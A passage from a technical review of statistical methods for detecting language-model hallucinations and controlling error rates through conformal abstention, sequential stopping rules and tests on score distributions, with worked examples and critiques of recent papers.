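The required size depends only on α, δ, ε and K, so an operator can calculate it before choosing a model or dataset. The table applies the condition to four scores with α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05.

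| Correct calibration prompts | ε | The four thresholds | Limit on the average false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 999 | 2 | 0.004, 0.008, 0.012, 0.016 | 3.3% |
| 1,999 | 1 | 0.006, 0.012, 0.018, 0.024 | 5.0% |
| 4,999 | 0.5 | 0.008, 0.016, 0.024, 0.032 | 6.7% |
| 20,999 | 0.2 | 0.010, 0.020, 0.030, 0.040 | 8.3% |

With about a thousand calibration prompts, an operator who wants 95% confidence in a 10% limit has to use thresholds that falsely flag at most 3.3% of correct prompts on average. This reduces detection power, and adding scores reduces it further. The published version of the paper compares seven scores. With that many scores and 1,000 calibration prompts at δ = 0.05, the condition pushes the lowest threshold below 1/1,001, the smallest possible p-value, so no single score could trigger a flag alone, however extreme it was.

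### A simpler correction that is often less strict

The Bonferroni correction divides α equally among the scores and looks only at the smallest p-value. It also holds under any dependence. Magesh and colleagues describe it as conservative, which is true for finding many separate effects among many hypotheses. Here, however, one rejection is enough to flag a prompt, and the factor H usually reduces power more than the rising thresholds increase it.

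With exact p-values, four scores and α = 0.10, Bonferroni flags a prompt if the smallest p-value is at most 0.025. The rising thresholds are 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048. They can flag a prompt that Bonferroni misses only if at least three p-values are between 0.025 and 0.048 and none is below 0.025.

The comparison favors Bonferroni more strongly with 999 calibration prompts. Bonferroni has to satisfy only four conditions instead of 16, and the same Beta calculation allows a threshold of 0.015 for the smallest p-value at α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05. Only prompts whose four p-values all equal 0.016 are flagged by the rising thresholds but not by Bonferroni. Bonferroni is therefore the better choice for an operator who wants the proven guarantee from a thousand prompts.

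### What a limit on false alarms leaves open

The theorem doesn't guarantee any minimum detection power. Magesh and colleagues explain that no such guarantee is possible without information about the inputs to be detected, since any chosen scores may not differ for those inputs. Combining scores doesn't help when a model repeats the same wrong date in all 20 answers, because all the scores measure disagreement among the answers.

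The guarantee also applies to prompts rather than to the single answer a user sees. Under the default rule, a prompt with 17 accepted answers out of 20 counts as hallucinating, so flagging it counts as a detection even though 85% of its answers are right. Because the standard is this strict, 56–85% of prompts in the experiments counted as hallucinating under the ROUGE-L labels.

Llama-2-13B hallucinated on 65% of the prompts from CoQA, a dataset of conversational questions, and the combined test detected 75% of those at a false alarm rate of 10%. At these rates, the model would have hallucinated on about 34% of the prompts that the test did not flag.

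### Detection power in 15 settings

Li and colleagues sampled answers at temperature 1.0 from small open models. Their main experiments tested four models on the question-answering sets HaluEval, CoQA and TriviaQA, using 1,000 calibration prompts and ten randomly chosen calibration sets. They relaxed the standard for a correct prompt to 16 of 20 accepted answers on HaluEval and 14 of 20 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. GSM8K had only 500 calibration prompts available. Sampling and scoring took about three days per test on one or two graphics processors, and combining the scores took less than 0.1 seconds.

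The table gives the percentage of hallucinating prompts detected at a 10% false alarm rate, using ROUGE-L labels. The seven single scores are semantic entropy and alpha semantic entropy (each both weighted by token probability and based on answer frequencies), a kernel version, the spectral eigenvalue score and lexical similarity.

| Dataset | Model | Worst single score | Best single score | Combined |
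|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Llama-2-13B | 41.5 | 71.8 | 75.7 |
| HaluEval | Mistral-7B | 35.7 | 69.9 | 71.7 |
| HaluEval | Llama-3.1-8B | 36.9 | 69.4 | 74.9 |
| HaluEval | DeepSeek-v2-Lite | 41.3 | 72.3 | 76.8 |
| CoQA | Llama-2-13B | 38.9 | 72.5 | 74.9 |
| CoQA | Mistral-7B | 36.6 | 73.6 | 75.8 |
| CoQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 37.1 | 72.1 | 74.2 |
| CoQA | DeepSeek-v2-Lite | 42.0 | 74.8 | 76.5 |
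| CoQA | Qwen3-4B | 1.4 | 58.1 | 40.7 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-2-13B | 30.1 | 84.9 | 85.8 |
| TriviaQA | Mistral-7B | 0.0 | 86.2 | 87.1 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 58.3 | 86.5 | 86.5 |
| TriviaQA | DeepSeek-v2-Lite | 60.3 | 88.8 | 89.8 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.2 | 32.7 | 18.2 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.8 | 63.9 | 44.2 |

In the 12 main settings, the combined test detected at least as much as the best single score, with a median gain of 2 percentage points. In the other three, it detected 14 to 20 points less. Qwen3-4B, the only reasoning model in the table, gives long answers that tend to differ slightly in meaning from one sample to the next, which makes cluster-based scores unreliable. Two of those scores had an AUROC below 0.4, so they tended to rank correct prompts as more suspicious than hallucinating ones. Most leading models now reason at length before answering, so this setting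 is probably more representative of current use than the other 14.

Combining scores is useful because an operator can't know in advance which one will work. Lexical similarity was the best single score in the three settings where it beat the combined test, but it detected no hallucinations on TriviaQA with Mistral-7B. This is probably because more than 10% of correct prompts there share its most suspicious value, so flagging any prompts would push the false alarm rate above 10%. In the combined test, a prompt with that value gets a lexical similarity p-value above 0.10, and detection depends on the other scores.

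Preparing the text differently can reverse the ranking of scores. In the first version, Li and colleagues reduced each mathematics answer to its final number before comparing answers. On GSM8K with Qwen2.5-Math, the spectral eigenvalue score detected 96% of hallucinating prompts, lexical similarity 0%, and the combined test about 92%. In the published version they kept the full solutions, and the spectral eigenvalue score detected 9%, lexical similarity 33%, and the combined test 18%. The two versions also used different calibration sizes, and the first had only 27 prompts for measuring false alarms in this setting, but differences this large are unlikely to be noise. Extracting the final answer, where there is one, seems to matter far more than how one combines the scores.

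The choice of scores also affects whether the combined test has the highest power. With the four scores used in the first version, it had the highest power in only three of the eight main settings.

Simpler ways of combining scores came close to the combined test in some settings. On HaluEval with ROUGE-L labels, averaging had 0.1 to 3.2 points less power. The gap was wider with Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, because lexical similarity became nearly useless and weakened the average. The combined test still had the highest power for all four models, at 75–78%, compared with 66–72% for averaging.

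### Did the false alarm rate stay within its limit?

These experiments don't answer that question, because neither version of the paper reports the false alarm rate under the thresholds in the theorem. In the first version, Li and colleagues state that they chose the coefficient α/((1 + ε)H) empirically to meet the 10% false alarm requirement. The published version likewise defines detection power at a false alarm rate of exactly 10%. The rate met its target because the researchers tuned the thresholds to meet it.

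The tuning cancels both H and ε, so the table's detection figures compare ways of ranking prompts but don't account for the detections lost to obtain the guarantee. An operator who used the theorem's thresholds with 1,000 calibration prompts would have a false alarm rate much lower than 10% and would detect fewer hallucinations than the table shows.

The researchers acknowledge in the first version that 1,000 prompts are too few for a strong theoretical guarantee. They repeated the main tests with 5,000 prompts from the training data, chosen to satisfy the theorem's condition on the number of prompts. Detection power rose by at least 1.2 points on CoQA and hardly changed on TriviaQA. But these tests didn't check the theorem either, because the researchers had again set the false alarm rate to 10%.

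They also pooled correct prompts from CoQA and TriviaQA for calibration and found that detection power changed by less than 2 points. They conclude that the variety of the calibration set mainly affects power and that the false alarm guarantee remains valid. The theorem doesn't support this, because it requires correct prompts in use to have the same distribution as those in the calibration set.

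The only direct check of the theorem's false alarm limit used images. Magesh and colleagues tested the theorem's thresholds with two datasets and two network architectures, and the measured false alarm rate stayed below the limit in all four combinations, close to it in one and well below it in another. The data for a similar check on language models already exist, because each of the 12 main settings had between about 1,100 and 2,100 correct prompts left over after calibration.

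## Limiting the error rate of answers by abstaining when samples disagree

The test of Li and colleagues limits how many correct prompts it flags, and FactTest limits how many wrong answers get through. An operator may care more about a simpler number, the share of user questions that get a wrong answer. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) limits this share. Its system answers only if enough further samples agree with its main answer, and otherwise says that it doesn't know. It sets the required number of agreeing samples using a general method introduced in *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022).

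### A limit on the average loss

Each question has a loss that depends on the threshold λ. For abstention, the loss is 1 if the system gives a wrong answer and 0 if it gives a correct one or abstains. The method requires that the loss has a known maximum, here 1, and that the loss never increases as λ rises. Raising λ can only turn answers into abstentions, so the second requirement holds as long as λ does not affect which answer the system gives.

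Take n calibration questions with known answers, and let k(λ) be the number that the system would answer wrongly at threshold λ. The operator uses the smallest λ for which

(k(λ) + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

To see where the added 1 comes from, suppose the operator already knew the loss of the next user's question. The operator could then find the smallest threshold λ′ at which the average loss over all n + 1 questions is at most α. Reordering the questions would not change λ′. If the questions are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at λ′ equals that average, which is at most α.

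In reality the operator doesn't know the new loss, so the rule uses the largest possible value, 1. The resulting threshold is at least λ′, and a higher threshold never increases the loss. The expected loss on the new question is therefore at most α.

As in ordinary conformal prediction, this limit holds only on average over calibration sets. If no threshold satisfies the condition, the system abstains on every question. This always happens when 1/(n + 1) is above α, so a 10% limit requires at least 9 calibration questions and a 5% limit at least 19.

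### Choosing one threshold

In an invented example, a model gets 30 of 100 calibration questions wrong, and its operator wants to limit the error rate to 10%. For each question, the operator samples ten more answers and uses the number that match the main answer as the score.

| Matches required | Questions answered | Wrong answers given | (k + 1)/(n + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 71 | 13 | 13.9% |
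| 7 | 65 | 10 | 10.9% |
| 8 | 58 | 7 | 7.9% |
| 9 | 49 | 5 | 5.9% |

The operator requires eight matches. A threshold of seven would have given exactly 10% wrong answers on the calibration questions, but the correction rules it out. Four of the ten further answers matched the false Suez date, so the system would abstain.

The seven wrong answers are 7% of all questions, 12% of the 58 answers that users see, and 23% of the 30 questions that the model got wrong. Conformal abstention limits the 7%, while FactTest limits the 23%. An accurate model can easily meet a limit on the share of all questions. If it is wrong on only 8% of questions, it can answer all of them and stay below a 10% limit.

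That limit is also more fragile. If the questions become harder and the model's error rate doubles to 60%, a system that still releases 23% of its wrong answers will answer 14% of all questions wrongly, whereas FactTest's limit would still hold.

### What the bound on the loss is for

Conformal risk control, like FactTest, allows scores with any range. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also tried scoring answers by their log-probability, which has no lower limit, and the guarantee was the same. Conformal risk control uses the range of the loss, and only to cap the one loss that the operator doesn't know, whereas Hoeffding's inequality uses the range of the scores to limit how far an average of independent draws can stray from its mean.

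The correction grows with the maximum loss. If the operator assigns a loss of 10 to a wrong drug dose and 1 to any other wrong answer, the 1 in the correction's numerator becomes 10. A limit of 0.1 on the expected loss then requires at least 99 calibration questions instead of 9.

With 100 calibration questions and a loss between 0 and 1, the correction adds about one percentage point to the observed error rate. A 95% upper confidence bound based on Hoeffding's inequality would add 12 points, which alone exceeds a 10% error limit, so the system would have to abstain from every question. The advantage of the confidence bound is that its guarantee applies to the operator's own calibration set.

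### How the system matches answers

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used a 2023 Gemini Pro model to generate a main answer at temperature 0 and ten further answers at temperature 0.9. For the match count, they prompted the same model with the question and two answers, asked it to rate the answers' similarity from 0 to 10, and counted the further answers whose similarity exceeded a cut-off. They included the question because two differently worded replies can be equivalent answers to one question but not to another.

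To compute the expected match count, the system lists all ten further answers in a single comparison prompt and asks the model how many mean the same as the main one. It then multiplies each possible number by the probability that the model gives it and adds the results. Unlike the match count, which takes only eleven values, this score can take any value between 0 and 10, but computing it requires access to token probabilities.

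The researchers also had to decide automatically which main answers were correct. For TriviaQA, which has short answers, they required at least half of the reference answer's words to appear in the model's answer. This rule made no mistakes in 100 cases checked by hand. On Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when someone could have visited a place, it made 13 mistakes, so they had Gemini Pro compare each answer with the reference and tuned the cut-off until 4 mistakes remained. Using the same correction, (4 + 1)/(100 + 1), they allow for a true error rate up to 5 percentage points higher than the measured one, which is a large allowance when the limit itself is 5% or 10%.

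### Results from 2024

The table gives the results with the largest calibration sets, which had 3,200 questions for Temporal Sequences and 800 for TriviaQA.

| Dataset and limit | Score | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Expected match count | 3.5% | 33% |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Match count | 1.5% | 41% |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Log-probability | 3.8% | 61% |
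| TriviaQA, 10% | Expected match count | 7.1% | 65% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Match count | 0% | 100% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Log-probability | 6.2% | 54% |

Agreement between samples was much more useful than log-probability for the longer answers of Temporal Sequences, but not for TriviaQA. As the formula predicts, with a 5% error limit the system refused to answer any question when it had 10 or 15 calibration questions, and began to answer when it had 20.

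The averages for smaller calibration sets suggest that the system refused every TriviaQA question when using the match count because the model too often repeated the same wrong answer in all its samples. With 100 calibration questions, the system refused 91.9% of questions and got 1.2% wrong, averaged over ten calibration sets. These figures fit nine sets on which it refused everything and one on which it answered 81% of questions and got 12% of all questions wrong. If so, the error rate exceeded the 10% limit even at the strictest usable threshold, and a larger calibration set only makes the system more certain to refuse.

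The paper also compares rules that should give 95% confidence for the operator's own calibration set, but these results don't fit its formulas. With ten calibration questions, its Hoeffding–Bentkus upper bound on the error rate is 26% even if the system gives no wrong answers, so a 5% limit should have made the system refuse every question. The paper reports that the system refused only 60% of Temporal Sequences questions with the expected match count. These figures are therefore not evidence about the high-confidence guarantee.

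### A 2026 test and its labels

*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) provides a stronger test of the average guarantee, using systems that translate questions into database queries. The researchers sampled 50 queries per question and grouped those that returned the same result. The system answered with a query from the largest group, and the answer's score was that group's share of the samples. The researchers calibrated four models on random halves of 508 questions with a 10% error limit. On the other halves, the models answered between 9.5% and 10.0% of all questions wrongly, averaged over 200 splits and three sets of samples, which is consistent with the theorem.

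However, the labels came from running each query on the single database supplied with the benchmark, where a wrong query can return the right table by luck. Two SQL experts, who did not see the automatic labels, later judged the answers of two of the models and found error rates of 20.0% and 17.2%. If the calibration labels count some wrong answers as correct, the true error rate in deployment can exceed the limit set with conformal risk control, and an evaluation that uses the same labels will not reveal this.

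### Errors among the answers given

Conformal abstention, like FactTest, doesn't limit the error rate among the answers that users see. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy to one that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The first model answers 0.05% of all questions wrongly and the second 8%, so the first looks 160 times safer. But its answers are wrong only a tenth as often, and the remaining factor of 16 comes from refusing more questions.

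Limiting the error rate among answered questions requires more abstention than limiting wrong answers as a share of all questions, even with a perfect score. Let μ be the model's error rate when it answers everything. With a score that identifies every wrong answer, limiting wrong answers to a share α of all questions requires refusing a share μ − α of the questions. Limiting them to a share α of the answers given requires refusing (μ − α)/(1 − α), because each refusal also reduces the number of answers. Liu, Qiao and colleagues cite the second expression as a minimum that Kotte proved for any method without assumptions about the distribution. For the example above, with μ = 0.30 and α = 0.10, the minimums are 20% and 22%. With the imperfect score in the table, 42% of questions were refused.

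Conformal risk control doesn't directly apply to the second kind of limit. To keep the error rate among answers at or below r, give each wrong answer a loss of 1 − r, each correct answer −r, and each abstention 0, and require an average of at most zero. The method's proof assumes that raising the threshold never increases the loss, but raising it past a correct answer increases that answer's loss from −r to 0. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that for some losses that can increase in this way, the method's expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever limit the operator sets.

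More calibration data can compensate when the loss is not monotone. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves that, with a fixed list of m possible thresholds and n calibration questions, the expected loss exceeds the limit by at most a term of order √(ln m/n). With 11 thresholds and 1,000 calibration questions, that term is about 0.05, ignoring a constant factor. By contrast, the loss that counts all questions needs a correction of only order 1/n.

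Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, use Bayes' rule to derive a lower bound on the accuracy of the answers given. The operator chooses what share of questions the system should answer. The score is the perplexity of a single answer, adjusted using measurements of the model's internal activations. Across six datasets, 75% of the answers given were correct on average.

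The proof has a gap because it treats c/n, the share of calibration questions the model got right, as the probability that it gets the next one right. Exchangeability only makes c/n correct on average over calibration sets. In the earlier example, where 51 of 58 answers were correct, the formula gives a lower bound of 86%, barely below the observed 88%. An ordinary 95% lower confidence limit is about 79%. Until someone repairs the proof, an operator would do better to choose a threshold on one labelled set and compute an ordinary confidence limit from the answers the model gives on another.

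### Disagreement about consequences

*Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) applies abstention to recovery from a cyberattack. The model proposes several actions and predicts how much longer recovery would take after each one. Consistency is exp(−βV), where V is the variance of these predictions and β is a constant. With β = 1, predictions of 4, 5 and 6 hours give a consistency of 0.51, and identical predictions give 1. If consistency is above a threshold, the system takes the action with the shortest predicted time. If it is below the threshold, the system abstains, tests that action in a simulated copy of the network or asks an expert, and has the model try again with the result.

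The operator sets the threshold using only hallucinated actions, which the paper defines as actions that don't reduce the expected time to recovery. Like FactTest, the theorem therefore limits the share of hallucinated actions that the system accepts, but its limit holds only on average over calibration sets.

Repeated attempts also weaken the guarantee. Suppose the model keeps proposing useless actions and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of passing the threshold. After ten attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. Feedback should improve the proposals, but it also changes their distribution, and the theorem requires them to come from the distribution used for calibration.

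### When to stop sampling

All these systems draw a fixed number of answers, which is wasteful if the first few already agree. Checking for agreement after every answer would save samples, but each check adds another chance of stopping because the answers agree by coincidence. A test designed for one fixed sample size therefore loses its error limit when it is repeated after every answer. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule that allows a check after every sample.

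The operator picks a target answer in advance, and the null hypothesis is that some other answer is at least as likely. The test works like a series of bets on the target against a rival, starting with a balance of 1. Each sample that gives the target multiplies the balance by 1 + λ, and each sample that gives the rival multiplies it by 1 − λ, where λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1. If the rival is at least as likely as the target, the balance does not grow on average, so by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 1/ε is at most ε.

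CITE combines several values of λ and requires a balance of 3/ε against the most frequent rival. This requirement uses a third of the permitted error, and the other two-thirds cover answers the model hasn't given yet. After t samples, the rule computes an upper limit u on the probability of any unseen answer, where u is the smallest value for which (1 − u)^t/u is at most ε/3. It stops only when a lower limit on the target's probability exceeds u.

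With 1859 as the target for the Suez question, ε = 0.05 and a single bet size of 0.5, the balance has to reach 60. In the original ten samples, four gave 1859 and five gave 1869, which leaves a balance of 0.16. If instead twelve samples gave 1859 and one gave 1869, the balance would be 65. The upper limit for unseen answers would then be 33%, which a target with twelve of thirteen samples should easily exceed, so the rule would certify 1859.

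The canal actually opened in 1869, but the certificate is still correct because it means only that 1859 is the model's most frequent answer. Ota and colleagues explicitly distinguish this from correctness. They motivate the method with emergency-room triage, where a model's output determines how soon a patient sees a doctor. There, ε would limit the chance of certifying an urgency level that isn't the model's most frequent one, but not the chance that the most frequent level is wrong for the patient.

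Other stopping rules have the same restriction. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) describes an earlier certificate by Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, which stops sampling when the leading answer's vote count exceeds that of all the others combined by a large enough margin. For ε = 0.05, the required lead after 100 samples is about 33 votes, compared with 25 for a single Hoeffding test. The certificate needs the larger lead because it allows checking at any time. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) instead guarantees the same output as a full vote of 16 samples. On 2,000 runs of multiple-choice questions, its rule saved 28.4% of the samples without changing any output, including the incorrect ones.

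A stopping rule can still reduce the number of samples needed for conformal abstention. The proof of conformal risk control holds for any score defined before calibration, including one computed from a varying number of samples. The operator could run the same stopping rule on every calibration question and every new one, use the leading answer's share of the votes as the score, and choose the threshold as before. The limit on wrong answers would then come from the labelled calibration questions, and the stopping rule would affect only the number of samples and the share of questions answered.

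## Score distributions that differ in ways a mean or an endpoint misses

The error limits of FactTest and the conformal methods hold for any score distributions, but a detector catches hallucinations only if its statistic responds to a difference between F₀ and F₁. CES uses the mean and the maximum, but two distributions can have the same mean and right endpoint and still have very different shapes.

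### A uniform score and a coin toss

Suppose the scores of correct outputs are uniform between 0 and 1, while each score of a hallucinated output is either 0 or 1 with equal probability.

| Statistic | Correct (uniform) | Hallucinated (coin) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right endpoint | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | 0.083 | 0.25 |
| Share of scores between 0.1 and 0.9 | 80% | 0% |
| Average maximum of ten draws | 0.91 | 0.999 |

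A single draw is enough to tell the two apart, because the coin gives only 0 or 1, values that a uniform score almost never takes. But as the number of draws grows, CES tends to √0.5, or about 0.71, for both kinds of output, so no fixed CES threshold separates them.

The maximum of ten draws differs slightly because the coin puts half its probability exactly on the endpoint. If correct outputs follow the coin instead, a maximum of exactly 1 becomes a sign of a correct output, and a detector that flags high maxima would flag the wrong outputs.

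The variance separates the two in either case. Replacing each score x with (x − 0.5)² turns this into a difference in means, so the test requires no new theory. The new score is always 0.25 for the coin and averages 0.083 for the uniform distribution, and its range is 0.25. By Hoeffding's formula, four draws are enough to keep the false alarm rate under 5% with a threshold of 0.25. The same method works for any difference in shape. If F₀ and F₁ give different probabilities to some set of values, a new score that is 1 inside the set and 0 outside it has different means under F₀ and F₁. However, the operator has to choose the set before testing, which requires knowing something about how hallucinated scores behave.

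Similarly, ten vague replies to the Suez Canal question could each score 0.50 against the main answer and so average 0.50. Five replies that clearly agree with the main answer and five that clearly disagree would give the same average, although the model gives no clear answer in the first case and two different dates in the second.

### Why the endpoints usually coincide

As in the Suez example, one contradicting sample can score close to 1 even when the main answer is correct. SelfCheckGPT's contradiction score depends only on the difference between the language-inference model's raw outputs for contradiction and entailment, and a difference of 4 already gives a score of 0.982. F₀ and F₁ will therefore usually both have upper endpoints close to 1.

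For token entropy, the endpoints of F₀ and F₁ probably coincide, because a free choice of wording also raises entropy. A correct reply about the Suez Canal could begin with "The", "It", "In" or "1869". If these four are equally likely, the entropy is ln 4, or 1.39 nats, close to the 1.6 nats at the wrong year in the earlier CES example. A choice among 100 equally likely words gives 4.6 nats. A large collection of correct answers is likely to contain many such tokens, so there is little reason to expect F₀ to end below F₁.

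Scores that cluster near 0 and 1 suit tests on the mean. If every score is exactly 0 or 1, the mean determines the whole distribution, and the number of ones contains all the information in an i.i.d. sample, so a test on the distribution's shape could gain nothing. With entailment scores, shape can therefore matter only through the vague replies that score in the middle.

### Do token entropies differ in shape?

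Villani and colleagues argue that the shape of the entropy distribution contains information that the mean does not. For each of their 80 combinations of model and dataset, they pooled the token entropies of all correct answers and, separately, those of all hallucinated answers. They compared the two pools using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance, the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distribution functions. The KS distance between the uniform score and the coin toss is 0.5.

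The pools differed significantly at the 5% level in 72 of the 80 settings. The median KS distance was 0.10, and the middle half of the distances ran from 0.06 to 0.13. The researchers then subtracted each pool's mean from its entropies, to remove any difference in means, and repeated the test, and the pools differed in all 80 settings.

The second result is weaker evidence than it appears. In eight settings, the pools differed significantly only after the researchers subtracted the means, which suggests that the subtraction itself created a difference. Entropy cannot be negative, and many tokens have an entropy close to 0. Suppose that 60% of the tokens in each pool have an entropy of exactly 0 and the pool means are 0.30 and 0.31 nats. Subtracting the means shifts these tokens to −0.30 in one pool and −0.31 in the other. The KS distance is then at least 0.60, even if the original distributions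 were almost identical.

Smooth distributions show the same effect. Suppose token entropies are exponentially distributed, with mean 0.30 in correct answers and 0.36 in hallucinated ones. Subtracting the means raises the KS distance from 0.07 to 0.15, so a large enough sample would show a significant difference in "shape". Yet for exponential distributions, the likelihood ratio depends only on the number of tokens and the sum of their entropies, so the average entropy is the best possible statistic for an answer of a given length.

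The result in all 80 settings rules out the possibility that hallucinated entropies are correct entropies plus a constant, which was already unlikely because entropy has a minimum of 0. Adding the maximum to the average raised median AUROC by only 0.001, which also suggests that these short answers contain little usable information beyond the mean.

### From thousands of tokens to one answer

A real difference between pools can be far too small to detect in one answer. Suppose 27% of 500 answers are hallucinated and each answer has ten tokens. The pools then contain 1,350 and 3,650 tokens, and a KS distance above about 0.043 is significant at the 5% level. For a single ten-token answer, the distance between its entropies and F₀ must exceed 0.41 to reject the hypothesis that the answer comes from F₀. The median distance of 0.10 is more than twice the first threshold but only a quarter of the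 second.

The DKW inequality gives an answer length sufficient to keep both false alarms and misses under 5%. With m independent tokens, a threshold of √(ln 40/(2m)) limits false alarms to that rate, and misses stay under it if the true distance exceeds the threshold by at least √(ln 20/(2m)). For a true distance of 0.10, the two terms must sum to at most 0.10, which takes 667 independent tokens, far more than these short answers contain.

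Villani and colleagues also drew random samples of 50 to 10,000 tokens from each pool and repeated the test. Of 3,200 tests, 65% were significant, and larger samples gave more significant results in most settings. But even the smallest sample was longer than a typical answer, and each sample mixed tokens from many answers. Most of the hallucinated pools probably contained far fewer than 10,000 tokens. If so, the largest samples must have included the same tokens repeatedly, which makes chance differences look significant.

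The pooled distance helps predict where detection will be easier. Across the settings, its rank correlation with the AUROC of CES was 0.66. With all ten models combined, the distance was 0.05 for GSM8K and more than 0.13 for TriviaQA.

### Why the full-distribution test did worse

Villani and colleagues tried using the whole distribution by computing the KS distance between one answer's entropies and a reference distribution, and flagging the answer if the distance was large. The median AUROC was 0.555 when the reference distribution came from correct answers and 0.526 when it came from all answers, compared with 0.653 for CES. Another appendix of the same paper gives 0.431 for the correct-answer version, with no explanation for the discrepancy.

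One likely reason for the poor result is that the KS distance ignores direction. If the entropies of all five tokens in an answer are below the median of F₀, or all five are above it, the distance is at least 0.5. When all five are below, the model generated the answer with unusual certainty, so it's more likely to be correct, but the test counts low entropy as evidence of hallucination just as it does high entropy.

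The distance also responds weakly to a single unusual token, which can change it by at most 1/m. In the earlier example, CES flagged the eight-token Suez sentence because of the high entropy at the year. At the points where the example specifies the reference distribution, the largest gap is 0.175. At that point, 0.3 nats, seven of the eight tokens are at or below the value, compared with 70% of the reference tokens. The answer therefore differs from the reference mainly in having more low entropies, and the distance is well below the 0.45 that an eight-token answer needs for significance.

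If the raw distance is the score, short answers look more suspicious than long ones. For correct answers with i.i.d. tokens, the distance averages about 0.40 with 4 tokens and 0.22 with 15. Using the test's p-value instead would correct this.

A test that can detect any difference is less sensitive to a particular difference than a test designed for it. In the exponential example, a test on the mean needs about 330 tokens to get both error rates down to 5%, while the KS test needs roughly 1,000.

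### A mean test needs only some shift in the mean

Despite the counterexamples, a mean test can work when F₀ and F₁ differ in shape as well as in mean. The false alarm bound in Theorem 5 of the CES paper involves only F₀, so no property of hallucinated outputs can invalidate it. In the long run, the power of a test on the average of i.i.d. scores depends only on whether F₁ has a higher mean than F₀, so F₁ can also have a different variance, a longer tail or several peaks.

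Real scores will also rarely have exactly equal means. If the coin in the first example gives 1 with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5, the means are 0.5 and 0.6, and a mean test works, but it may be very inefficient. Hoeffding's formula gives 600 as the number of draws needed to keep both error rates under 5%, while a detector that checks whether the score is exactly 0 or 1 still needs only one.

For token entropies, the mean therefore seems a reasonable default. A shape-based test would have to rely on a specific difference that recurs across prompts and is large enough to detect in about ten tokens, and experiments so far haven't shown one. Sampled answers pose a more serious problem, because the scores of some hallucinations hardly differ from those of correct outputs.

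### Errors that repeat across samples

Some wrong answers vary between samples, while others stay the same. Darshan, A and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, measured how much this difference affects detection. They tested two ordinary language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and two diffusion language models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, which fill in masked tokens over many steps instead of writing from left to right. For each model, they sampled three answers per question for 200 to 1,050 questions from each of TriviaQA, HotpotQA and PopQA.

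The researchers counted a prompt as hallucinated if none of its three answers contained the reference answer. They classified the error as repeated ("Ghost") if at least two of the wrong answers matched, and as varying ("Flickering") otherwise. They then measured how well disagreement among the three answers separated each kind of error from the correct prompts.

The table gives the results for TriviaQA. The AUROC for all errors is the average of the AUROCs for the two kinds of error, weighted by how common each kind is.

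| Model | Repeated share of hallucinations | AUROC, repeated errors | AUROC, varying errors | AUROC, all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 77.4% | 0.506 | 0.963 | 0.61 |
| Dream-7B | 30.3% | 0.511 | 0.881 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.9% | 0.515 | 0.948 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.5% | 0.546 | 0.927 | 0.67 |

Disagreement has a much higher overall AUROC for Dream than for LLaDA, entirely because Dream has fewer repeated errors. It is no better at detecting Dream's repeated errors than LLaDA's, and it is worse at detecting Dream's varying ones. Across all 12 combinations of model and dataset, the AUROC was between 0.34 and 0.55 for repeated errors and between 0.80 and 0.96 for varying ones.

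Much of this gap follows from the definitions. With three samples, a varying error is one where no two answers match, so disagreement is always at its maximum. Darshan and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also tested other scores on the same two groups. The gap in AUROC shrank to between 0.13 and 0.29 when they measured word overlap between the full responses, and to between 0.08 and 0.26 when they measured distances between embeddings of the responses. Both gaps were statistically significant in all 12 settings.

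These scores still came from the same three answers that determined the groups. The strictest check took 18 samples from LLaDA for each of 150 questions, using nine to classify the error and the other nine to compute the score. The word-overlap gap was 0.31 on TriviaQA, 0.14 on HotpotQA and 0.07 on PopQA, and the embedding gap on PopQA was only 0.02. The difference in detectability therefore seems real on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, but the check covered only one model and 50 questions per dataset.

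The share of repeated errors is less certain. Measured by word overlap, it was between 16% and 77% across the 12 settings. Requiring answers to entail each other in both directions lowered it to between 7% and 56%. The repeated errors also include some refusals. For example, Llama answered three times that it could not determine a cathedral's religion, which counts as a repeated hallucination.

Whether an error repeats also depends on the model. LLaDA and Dream both hallucinated on 347 questions. On 181 of them, LLaDA repeated an error and Dream varied, while the reverse happened on 17. For the title of Charles Dickens's last, unfinished novel, LLaDA gave *Bleak House* in all three samples and Dream gave three different wrong answers.

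### When extra samples stop helping

Suppose 60% of a model's hallucinations are repeated errors and 40% are varying ones. Each further sample disagrees with the main answer with probability 0.6 if that answer is a varying error, and with probability 0.1 if it is correct or a repeated error. The detector flags an answer if the number of samples that disagree with it reaches a threshold, which is the smallest number that keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5%.

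| Further samples | Disagreements required | False alarm rate | Varying errors detected | All hallucinations detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.9% | 68% | 28% |
| 10 | 4 | 1.3% | 95% | 39% |
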